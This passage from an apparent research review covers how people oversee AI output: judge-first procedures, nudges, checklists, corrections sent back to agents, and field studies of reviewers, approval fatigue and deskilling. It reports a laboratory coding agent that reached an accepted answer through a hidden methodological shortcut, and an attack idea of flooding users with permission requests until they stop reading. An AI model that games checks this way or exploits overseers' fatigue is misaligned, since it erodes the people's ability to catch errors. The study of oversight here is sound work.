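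Suspicion fades, which makes it an unreliable trigger. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The counts are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. Seeing how the previous round had turned out didn't correct people's overconfidence either.

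### Judging first and other forcing techniques

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a person's quick, intuitive thinking to make them reason more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists, take "diagnostic time-outs" or have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. The judge-first procedure applies this idea to AI advice.

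In an influential early test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 members of the American public photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and otherwise pointed to one already low in carbohydrates. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The rest faced one of three forcing techniques, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

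| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing techniques more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected. But people who never saw the AI still did far better on the same questions, so forcing undid only about half of the harm from the wrong suggestions. The three techniques did not differ significantly, so judging first had no clear advantage over a 30-second wait.

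Forcing also made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. The forced groups seem to have rejected slightly more good advice, which cancelled most of their gain. An organisation would still want that trade if missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct output.

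People handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation might therefore drop a useful procedure because staff complain about it. Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait called need for cognition. The evidence is mixed. Only people high in this trait improved significantly on the harder measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

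Studies of diagnosis without AI give less reason for optimism. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) cite a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues as evidence that cognitive forcing failed to reduce errors. The researchers taught forcing strategies to 145 medical students during an emergency medicine placement and compared them with 46 students without this training. Some test cases had a second diagnosis that students might miss if they stopped at the first. The trained students found it 54% of the time and the others 48%, a difference that chance could explain. When the correct diagnosis was uncommon, 45% of each group found it.

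The unsuccessful training tried to teach students to apply a forcing strategy themselves, so they still had to remember it and recognise when to use it. A procedure is supposed to make that unnecessary. With only 46 students in the comparison group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes mixed results from similar training, including a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on written cases.

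*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing techniques built into the task also failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The heart-sound trial, published in November 2026, found no overall benefit from judging first. It deserves more weight than the meal experiment for oversight in hospitals, because its participants were doctors and final-year medical students doing a clinical task. The meal experiment is better evidence that forcing can have some effect, because it had four times as many participants and an AI that was wrong at a steady rate.

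A simple calculation shows why judging first may not be enough. Suppose a reviewer answers a yes-or-no question before seeing the AI's wrong answer, and never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. The catch rate is then

catch rate = P(first answer right) × P(keeps it | AI disagrees)

A hypothetical reviewer whose first answers are right 80% of the time, but who keeps only 65% of those right answers after the AI disagrees, has a catch rate of 52%. The judge-first group had the same catch rate in the last block of the heart-sound trial. Judging first protects the accuracy of the first answer, because the AI can't influence an answer that the reviewer has already given. Whether the reviewer then keeps a right answer still depends on their confidence, which was falling in that trial.

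A stronger procedure would specify what happens after a disagreement. Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians judge first, or at the same time as the AI, and that an independent second clinician reviews any case where the first clinician and the AI disagree. In the earlier example of a doctor and a diagnostic program, about 26% of cases would need a second opinion. That is expensive and doesn't guarantee a rescue. The second clinician may make the same mistake as the AI, as Berger and colleagues' tiebreakers often did.

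The procedure may also need to hide the reviewer's answer from the AI. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), in which a language model and a clinician both gave diagnoses. The model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. The analysis was small and done after the trial, but the difference is large.

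Judging first has two other uses, even if it doesn't raise the catch rate. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that it may preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time. It also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's result. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends storing this initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often people change a right answer to a wrong one. A hospital that stores only final decisions can't tell whether a doctor missed a tumour or saw it and then dismissed it because of the AI's result.

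### A nudge towards doubtful advice

Reviewers who judge first have to do the whole task on every case. It takes less work to direct their effort to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who ran the earlier chatbot trial in Pakistan, tested this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases to 72 doctors who had AI training. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

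Half of the experiment's design was a *nudge*, a prompt that steers people's choices without restricting them. Doctors in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations. Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in then scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

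The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. A gain of that size would close about half of the 14-point gap in the team's earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and groups of doctors.

The reported gain is an average over all six cases and doesn't separate correct from incorrect advice. Because there were three cases of each kind, the overall gain is the mean of the two separate gains:

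7.6 = ½ × (gain with wrong advice + gain with correct advice)

If the nudge had no effect on cases with correct advice, it raised scores by about 15 points where the advice was wrong. If the warning led some doctors to reject good recommendations, lowering scores by 5 points on cases with correct advice, the gain where the advice was wrong was about 20 points. The nudge could also have helped equally on both. These possibilities have very different implications for oversight. According to the registration, as copied in Clinical Trials Finder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the main question is whether the nudge reduces uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations, which an overall score measures only indirectly.

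The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together. The traffic light seems more likely to have produced the effect, since, unlike the benchmark figure, it distinguished between cases. An accuracy figure may even have backfired in the heart-sound trial. A trial with separate groups for the two parts could settle this.

A harder problem is that the traffic light may not work on errors that nobody planted. The researchers chose the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models may rate the same wrong answer as plausible and show a green light, giving the doctor another reason to accept it. The correlated errors that Shi and colleagues found between two leading models suggest that this would happen fairly often. The nudge's benefit in a hospital could therefore be well below 7.6 points.

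### The surgical safety checklist

A red light tells a doctor to be careful but doesn't specify what to do. A checklist does. The surgical safety checklist of the World Health Organization (WHO) has 19 items and divides them between three pauses:

- *Sign in*, before the anaesthetic: staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site, and check for allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of heavy bleeding.
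- *Time out*, before the first cut: everyone gives their name and role, the team confirms the patient and procedure again, and staff say whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour.
- *Sign out*, before the patient leaves: the nurse confirms the count of instruments and sponges, the labels on any specimens, and any equipment problems.

The design covers all three parts of a procedure. The pauses set when people check, the items set what they check, and the operation isn't supposed to continue until the team has finished. Reading the items aloud also lets a nurse raise a problem without interrupting the surgeon.

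Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical safety checklist at hospitals in eight cities, compared patients before and after, and found that deaths fell by almost half (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*). Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical safety checklists and found almost no change in deaths (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*).

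| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

The Ontario study had enough data to rule out the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues reported. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of death ran from 0.80 to 1.03, so the true effect could be a reduction of up to about a fifth.

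Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that Ontario's hospitals had probably not really used the checklist. The province made hospitals publish their compliance, and they reported almost perfect figures. However, staff can tick a box without stopping to talk, and hospitals that must publish their compliance have an incentive to get the boxes ticked. Leape's explanation is plausible, but Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating theatres to test it. Without such observations, defenders of any checklist could blame any disappointing result on improper use.

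Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, since their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate Haynes and colleagues recorded afterwards. This may explain part of the difference in deaths. It is a less convincing explanation for complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the study's four richer hospitals, where staff and equipment were presumably more like Ontario's.

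The early study may have overstated the benefit as well. It had no comparison hospitals, and the staff knew that researchers were watching them. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Even if nobody who received all six had died, and the risk for everyone else had stayed the same, that increase would have reduced the death rate only from 1.5% to about 1.0%. The actual rate fell to 0.8%. Partial improvements in the six measures, better teamwork or other changes at the hospitals must account for the rest of the drop.

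Haugen and colleagues (2015) provided stronger evidence in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. A checklist can therefore help, but ordering people to adopt one may not be enough, and compliance figures can't show whether staff carried out the steps on it.

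### Checklists for judgement and for AI output

Most items on the surgical checklist concern facts that someone in the room can verify within seconds, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics. Reviewing a diagnosis requires judgement, which a list can only remind the reviewer to use. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested such a list on doctors and medical students who were solving ten written cases without AI. After each case, the treatment group had to complete SLOW, an on-screen checklist that covered whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be.

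The checklist group solved an average of 2.8 cases and the control group 3.1. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 cases worse to 0.45 better, which excludes the improvement of about one case in ten that the researchers had hoped for. The groups took about the same time, roughly 25 minutes with the checklist and 23 without. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some participants clicked through the prompts to reach the next question, much as surgical staff may tick boxes without talking.

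A serious weakness of the trial is that only 76 of the 300 people who started gave answers good enough to analyse, and the people who persisted may differ from those who gave up. In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors worked through cases aloud. Most of those who used the checklist liked it, and the researchers thought it sometimes led to safer plans even when the diagnosis was still wrong. But doctors' approval is weak evidence of accuracy, and in the meal experiment the most helpful designs were the least popular.

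The closest comparison for AI output is the list of requirements and assumptions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added to an agent's record. It didn't help people catch more wrong answers. The list came from the agent's own account, so reviewers didn't have to complete it themselves. In surgery, by contrast, a nurse counts the sponges rather than asking the surgeon whether any are missing.

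*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure closer to the surgical model for checking AI judgement in science. The reviewer works out the answer independently, keeps a verified copy and deliberately changes one detail. The reviewer then compares the AI's responses with and without an explicit instruction to audit the work, recalculates quantities from the original inputs, and uses quotations from the evidence to locate any disagreement. Finally, the reviewer records the time and the conditions of access. Unlike a tick next to "Are you sure?", these steps produce something a colleague can inspect, such as a calculation.

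The procedure requires somebody who already knows the answer or can derive it, which removes much of the reason for using AI on a routine case. It therefore looks more practical for periodic tests of a system than for checking every output. To test whether it helps reviewers, researchers would need to give two groups the same AI outputs with the same planted errors and let only one group use the procedure. They would have to count false alarms as well as errors caught, since a list of possible faults could encourage people to find faults that aren't there.

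### What the reviewer sends back to the AI

Many systems let a reviewer only accept or reject the AI's work. Rejection is enough if a person then takes over the task, but if the AI carries on, the outcome also depends on what it does with the feedback. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* using 300 medical cases: 96 from a Chinese cardiology department, 96 from an American hospital database and 108 from teaching materials. AI systems worked through each case in stages. At each stage, they saw only the evidence that would have been available at the time and recommended tests, treatments and whether to send the patient home.

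The researchers stopped each case at the AI's first serious error and continued it from the same point with different feedback. In one version, the AI got no feedback. In another, it was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In a third, it received a *structured correction*, which described the problem, gave the right action and the reason for it, listed acceptable next steps and withdrew any false information.

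| Feedback | First error resolved at the next stage | New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection had almost no effect on whether an error was resolved. A reviewer who rejected every error this way would therefore leave nearly as many unresolved as one who rejected none, so improving the reviewer's catch rate would be pointless. With structured corrections, a reviewer who caught 60% of the errors would leave 46% unresolved, compared with 76% for one who caught none. The same content in ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of errors, so the benefit came from the content of the correction rather than its format.

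A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, acted as a judge and identified the first errors. A model also drafted the corrections, using the judge's description of each error and the evidence available at that stage. No doctor reviewed the AI's work as it went along or wrote the corrections. The table is based on ratings by three annotators, from a pool of ten with clinical backgrounds, who rated the continuations of 150 errors without knowing which feedback each had received. Senior physicians settled the widest disagreements.

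The clinicians confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 cases. In many of the others, the AI may have received a correction for an acceptable decision. The advantage of structured corrections over bare rejections was slightly larger in the 84 confirmed cases (54 percentage points, compared with 49 overall), so corrections of acceptable decisions don't explain the main result. The clinicians also considered 72% of the corrections valid and thought that 9% introduced a new risk.

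Deciding what counted as an error was difficult. In a pilot where all ten annotators rated the same 50 first errors, their agreement was only 0.28 on whether there was an error and 0.16 on whether the decision could cause moderate or severe harm, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judge was much stricter than the clinicians, rating 50% of all decisions potentially unsafe compared with their 23.5%. A hospital that relied on a model for such ratings would therefore get very different results.

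The study therefore shows how AI systems respond to a detailed correction, but not whether a busy doctor would write one as good. A doctor may notice that something is wrong without knowing the right action, or may know the right action but not have time to explain it. Hospitals could have a model draft the correction and a doctor approve it, but the doctor would then have a second AI output to check.

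New problems were 10.5 percentage points more common after structured corrections than after bare rejections (confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Chen and colleagues suspect that the AI kept following corrections after new evidence had made them out of date. For example, correct advice to monitor a patient may become dangerous the next day, when a blood test shows a heart attack. In support, they report that claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after structured corrections and 13% after bare rejections. Given the rates in the table, such claims account for only about a third of the increase.

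Some of the rest may come from the researchers counting a problem as new only if it was unrelated to the original error. Three-quarters of the original errors remained after a bare rejection, and harm that followed from them wasn't counted as new. The AI systems might also have taken more actions after a detailed correction, giving them more chances to make a mistake.

For every 100 first errors, structured corrections resolved about 49 more than bare rejections and led to new problems in about 10 more cases. That is a net benefit unless the new problems are much more serious than the old ones. But only 39.6% of cases with a structured correction ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem within two stages. A reviewer who sends a correction and moves on to the next patient would miss many of the later failures, so the procedure should also require a check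 of the AI's next few decisions, especially when new test results arrive.

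## Observation of reviewers in working settings

Participants in an experiment usually have a single task, nobody waiting for them and no real patient to harm. Reviewers at work have other duties and make decisions that affect real people, but they also have more information, such as an old case file or a memory of the patient. Studies of people at work capture these conditions, but they usually lack a known right answer. For example, researchers can't look up how much danger a child was really in when a caseworker overruled a risk score.

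Researchers can partly make up for this by recalculating what a program should have shown, comparing an AI's draft with the records behind it, or asking experts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, used an expert panel to judge whether clinicians had been right to follow or ignore the AI's advice when it raised a high-severity alert. Such judgements can be unreliable. In Chen and colleagues' study of structured corrections, clinicians agreed little on which of the AI's decisions were errors.

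### A child-welfare hotline with a faulty score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that estimates a family's risk from administrative records and displays a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated.

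The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some of the program's inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the actions they had taken.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the program flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were also good at spotting cases that the program underrated. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings support these choices, since after visiting the families they accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

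Besides seeing the score, the workers heard the caller's account and could open the county's records on the family, including earlier contact with child welfare and any criminal history. If the program wrongly counted a family's earlier referrals as zero, the worker could see the true number in the file. The workers had also learned to assess calls before the program existed, so they knew how to interpret hundreds of pieces of data without it.

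These results don't show how often workers noticed that a score was wrong, because a worker who ignored the program and judged every case from the records would also have agreed more with the correct scores than with the faulty ones. The workers did pay some attention to the program. Among cases whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the program was introduced to 71% afterwards. But as with the Moscow radiologists, it isn't clear how many of the rescues came from checking the program's output.

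The recalculated scores may also make the workers look better than they were. Some scores changed because staff later updated the records, for example to identify a different person as the perpetrator. If investigations led to such updates, a worker's decision to investigate could have raised the "correct" score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates probably mattered less than the faulty queries.

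Even on these figures, the workers rejected only 43% of the mistaken flags, compared with 34% of all flags. This implies a sensitivity (*d′*) of at least 0.24, far below the figure of about 1.5 for the intensive-care doctors who reviewed drug doses. The comparison is a little unfair to the hotline workers, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, while the unsafe doses were extreme. A worker could also believe a high score and still have a good reason not to investigate, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

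The workers apparently corrected individual cases without discovering the underlying fault. They saw only the final score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have spotted the fault if the program had displayed its inputs. However, they might instead have trusted those inputs and stopped opening the original records, which were their best protection against the fault.

### What doctors corrected in discharge documents

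The hotline workers could compare a score with the facts behind it. A doctor who signs an AI's draft can make a similar comparison, but some errors are much easier to find this way than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial in a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by a language model for a doctor to edit and sign. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

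| Error in the AI's draft | Number | Corrected before signing | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that the record did not support | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% |

The numbers are small, but the difference is too large for chance to explain easily. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations.

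The most likely reason is that an unsupported addition conflicts with something the doctor knows. Suppose a draft says the doctor told the parents to return in two days. A doctor who gave no such advice may well notice, because they were there. A doctor who can't remember can check the record, find nothing and delete the sentence.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation starts from something the doctor wrote. In English-language notes, for example, "BS normal" can mean that a child's breath sounds or bowel sounds were normal. If the doctor meant breath sounds and the draft says bowel sounds, the sentence still looks like an ordinary finding and may even be true. Checking the original note doesn't help, because "BS normal" fits both readings. The doctor has to remember what they meant, and has no particular reason to question the draft.

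Doctors may also have noticed some wrong expansions and left them in because they seemed harmless. The trial found no serious discrepancies in the final records meant for physicians, but with only 58 AI-assisted cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors in the table survived, so frequent editing does not show that review was careful. Yesil recommends comparing unedited drafts with final records to see what reviewers miss. A hospital could also avoid relying on the reviewer to check abbreviations by having the software expand only those with a single approved meaning and prompt the doctor to clarify the rest.

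### Developers and their coding agents

A doctor can read a short discharge document in full, but software developers who use AI agents often face far more code than they can comfortably read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise agents. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

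Much of the oversight happened before the agent started. Developers restricted what it could delete, gave it standing instructions, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through often failed, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

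Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished code, which developers found hard because they hadn't written it. One spent a long time working out where to change a font size. Each correction also required more review, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code while fixing the problem.

Developers coped by using four shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had also passed the automatic checks. They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. They also trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well, even though they were least able to catch its errors there. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line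 and deciding the code looked fine.

Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is useful only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two leading models were strongly correlated.

The amount of checking also varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system. Another let the agent work freely on prototypes meant only for demonstration. This is sensible, because a missed error in a prototype usually does little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations to systems that nobody can follow in full, rather than laziness. Whether a shortcut is good depends on how often it lets a serious error through, which interviews can't measure.

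The interviews have other limits. They took place in July and August 2025, and the participants were heavy users at well-resourced companies who mostly gave their agents small tasks. Skipping live monitoring is more dangerous when an agent works for hours, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

People may also overstate their own checking. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, but they could have counted anything from a quick glance to a full comparison with another source.

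### Agents in scientific laboratories

An agent can reach a correct result by a wrong method. Passi and Singh (2026) describe such a case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, based on their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory was testing how well coding agents performed ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off.

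The laboratory usually calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

No reviewer, however skilled or attentive, could have caught this error from the result alone. The shortcut would matter a great deal in another dataset if the chosen fly were much faster or slower than the rest. A reviewer therefore needs to see the method if the agent will repeat the task, or if other scientists will rely on the claim that it measured every fly.

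Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

A scientist at the laboratory used a quicker check for a different task, in which the agent had to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If this doesn't happen, something went wrong before the agent started classifying steps. This is a good cue in Kahneman and Klein's sense because it depends on how flies walk, not on how convincing the agent's account sounds.

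The plot can't expose every error. Some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this will attach every label to the neighbouring frame, but the legs will still alternate and the plot will look plausible. If a leg spent ten frames on the ground and then ten in the air, for example, the shift would make one label in ten wrong. These errors would all occur when the leg lands or lifts, which are the moments that matter to a scientist measuring the timing of steps.

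These researchers were testing the agents, so they were looking for failures and had reference answers to compare with. Scientists who use an agent to save time would probably examine its method less closely. The cases show how errors can go unnoticed, but they don't measure how often reviewers catch them.

Complete records of a team's work let researchers count some of the corrections. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation*, had AI agents run X-ray experiments on films of tiny crystals at a large research facility. A scientist set the goals, and specialised agents controlled the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The work took more than 50 hours across three sessions. Afterwards, language models reviewed the messages to identify who made each mistake, who caught it and who reported the repair.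 Human annotators and models from another company independently assessed samples of the results.

Between 59% and 68% of the error corrections in each session involved more than one participant. This supports the idea that a rescue can be shared, with one participant noticing a problem and another fixing it. The participants included the agents, so these figures are not rates of human rescue. The audit counts only corrected errors, so it can't show what everyone missed. Luthra and colleagues cite research by Luo and colleagues in which reviewers found many failures in AI-run research hard to detect from the finished paper but much easier to detect with the full record and code.

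### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, change a file or spend money, so the user can stop a harmful action. But after approving many requests, people may stop paying attention to what they are approving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this as *approval fatigue* in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

The user of an agent has to do their own task while overseeing the agent. To judge a request properly, they have to remember the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee what the action might affect. Approving takes one click, and most requests are harmless, so careful checking usually ends in approval anyway. As in visual searches for rare targets, such as baggage screening, people come to expect nothing wrong and become less likely to object. Unlike a baggage screener, the user also has a reason to approve because refusing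 delays their own work.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it, for instance by triggering so many requests that the user stops reading them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive long before any visible failure. This is more likely when several agents work together, because they can produce requests faster than one person can consider them.

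Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage can spread beyond the individual user. Developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach later models that bad actions are acceptable. Their position paper draws on earlier research and users' accounts. It gives good reasons to expect approval fatigue, but it doesn't measure how common it is or how many harmful actions get through because of it.

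Developers of agents can at least count approvals. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. That rate could come from inattentive users, or equally from careful users whose agent mostly makes reasonable requests. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. Both could approve 93% of them, even if one reads every request carefully and the other refuses 7% at random.

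| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 20 | 18 | about 1 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 980 | 52 | about 69 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 7% |

A perfect reviewer in this example would approve 98% of the requests, more than either user. An approval rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved refusal. It would be more informative to know whether people refuse dangerous requests more often than routine ones and take longer over them. If both differences shrank as the day went on, that would be much better evidence of fatigue.

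Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

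That would be a reasonable way to save attention for the moments that need it. However, an interruption doesn't prove that the user caught an error, since people also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would create more reasons to interrupt. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, most of whom used agents every day, said they rarely watched the agents work.

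Other signs of attention can also fade with routine use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant that a European university hospital tested with 28 doctors for a month and then offered to all its clinicians. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations, but they sent less feedback than the pilot doctors had. Yuksel concludes that routine use discourages voluntary reporting, though the pilot doctors may have been keener to comment, or later users may have had fewer problems. Whatever the reason, the hospital can't treat a lack of complaints as proof that the assistant is working well.

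### Loss of skill

A reviewer who is tired of approving requests may recover after a rest, but lost skill in judging them would be harder to regain. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose skills they no longer practised, and a study of colonoscopy has since provided some of the most direct evidence that this happens when people work with AI.

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI programs can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a program at the end of 2021. They compared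 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, when doctors used the program for only some examinations.

| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the decline reflects a real change in the doctors, they would fail to find an adenoma in about six more patients who have one for every 100 examinations without AI.

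The study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because the researchers compared different periods and had no group of doctors who never used the program. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The doctors were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations compared with 795 in the earlier one, and a hurried examination can miss more adenomas.

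The rate with AI adds to the doubt because it was lower than the original 28.4%. If the program helps doctors find adenomas and nothing else had changed, the rate should have been higher. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have reduced both later rates. So could a loss of skill large enough to cancel the program's benefit, since the doctor still has to steer the camera and inspect the bowel wall. The study's design can't separate these explanations.

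Even if AI was responsible, these doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may have got used to waiting for a marking on the screen and searched less actively when none could appear. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. Researchers could test this by showing the same doctors recorded examinations with known adenomas before and after a period with AI, and again after a few weeks without it.

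In either case, a hospital that measured its doctors' unaided accuracy before introducing an AI could no longer assume that they would perform as well when the program failed. It would need to test them again.

Mitchell and colleagues share Bainbridge's concern that people who learn a job with automation from the start may never acquire the skills to take over. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether hotline workers who joined after the program was introduced would correct its mistakes as well as their experienced colleagues did.

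## Case reports of successful and failed intervention

Studies of routine work seldom capture a disaster or a dramatic rescue, because both are rare. Case reports can fill this gap, because an investigator can trace a single event from the machine's first error to the final outcome and see how the steps of a rescue depend on each other.

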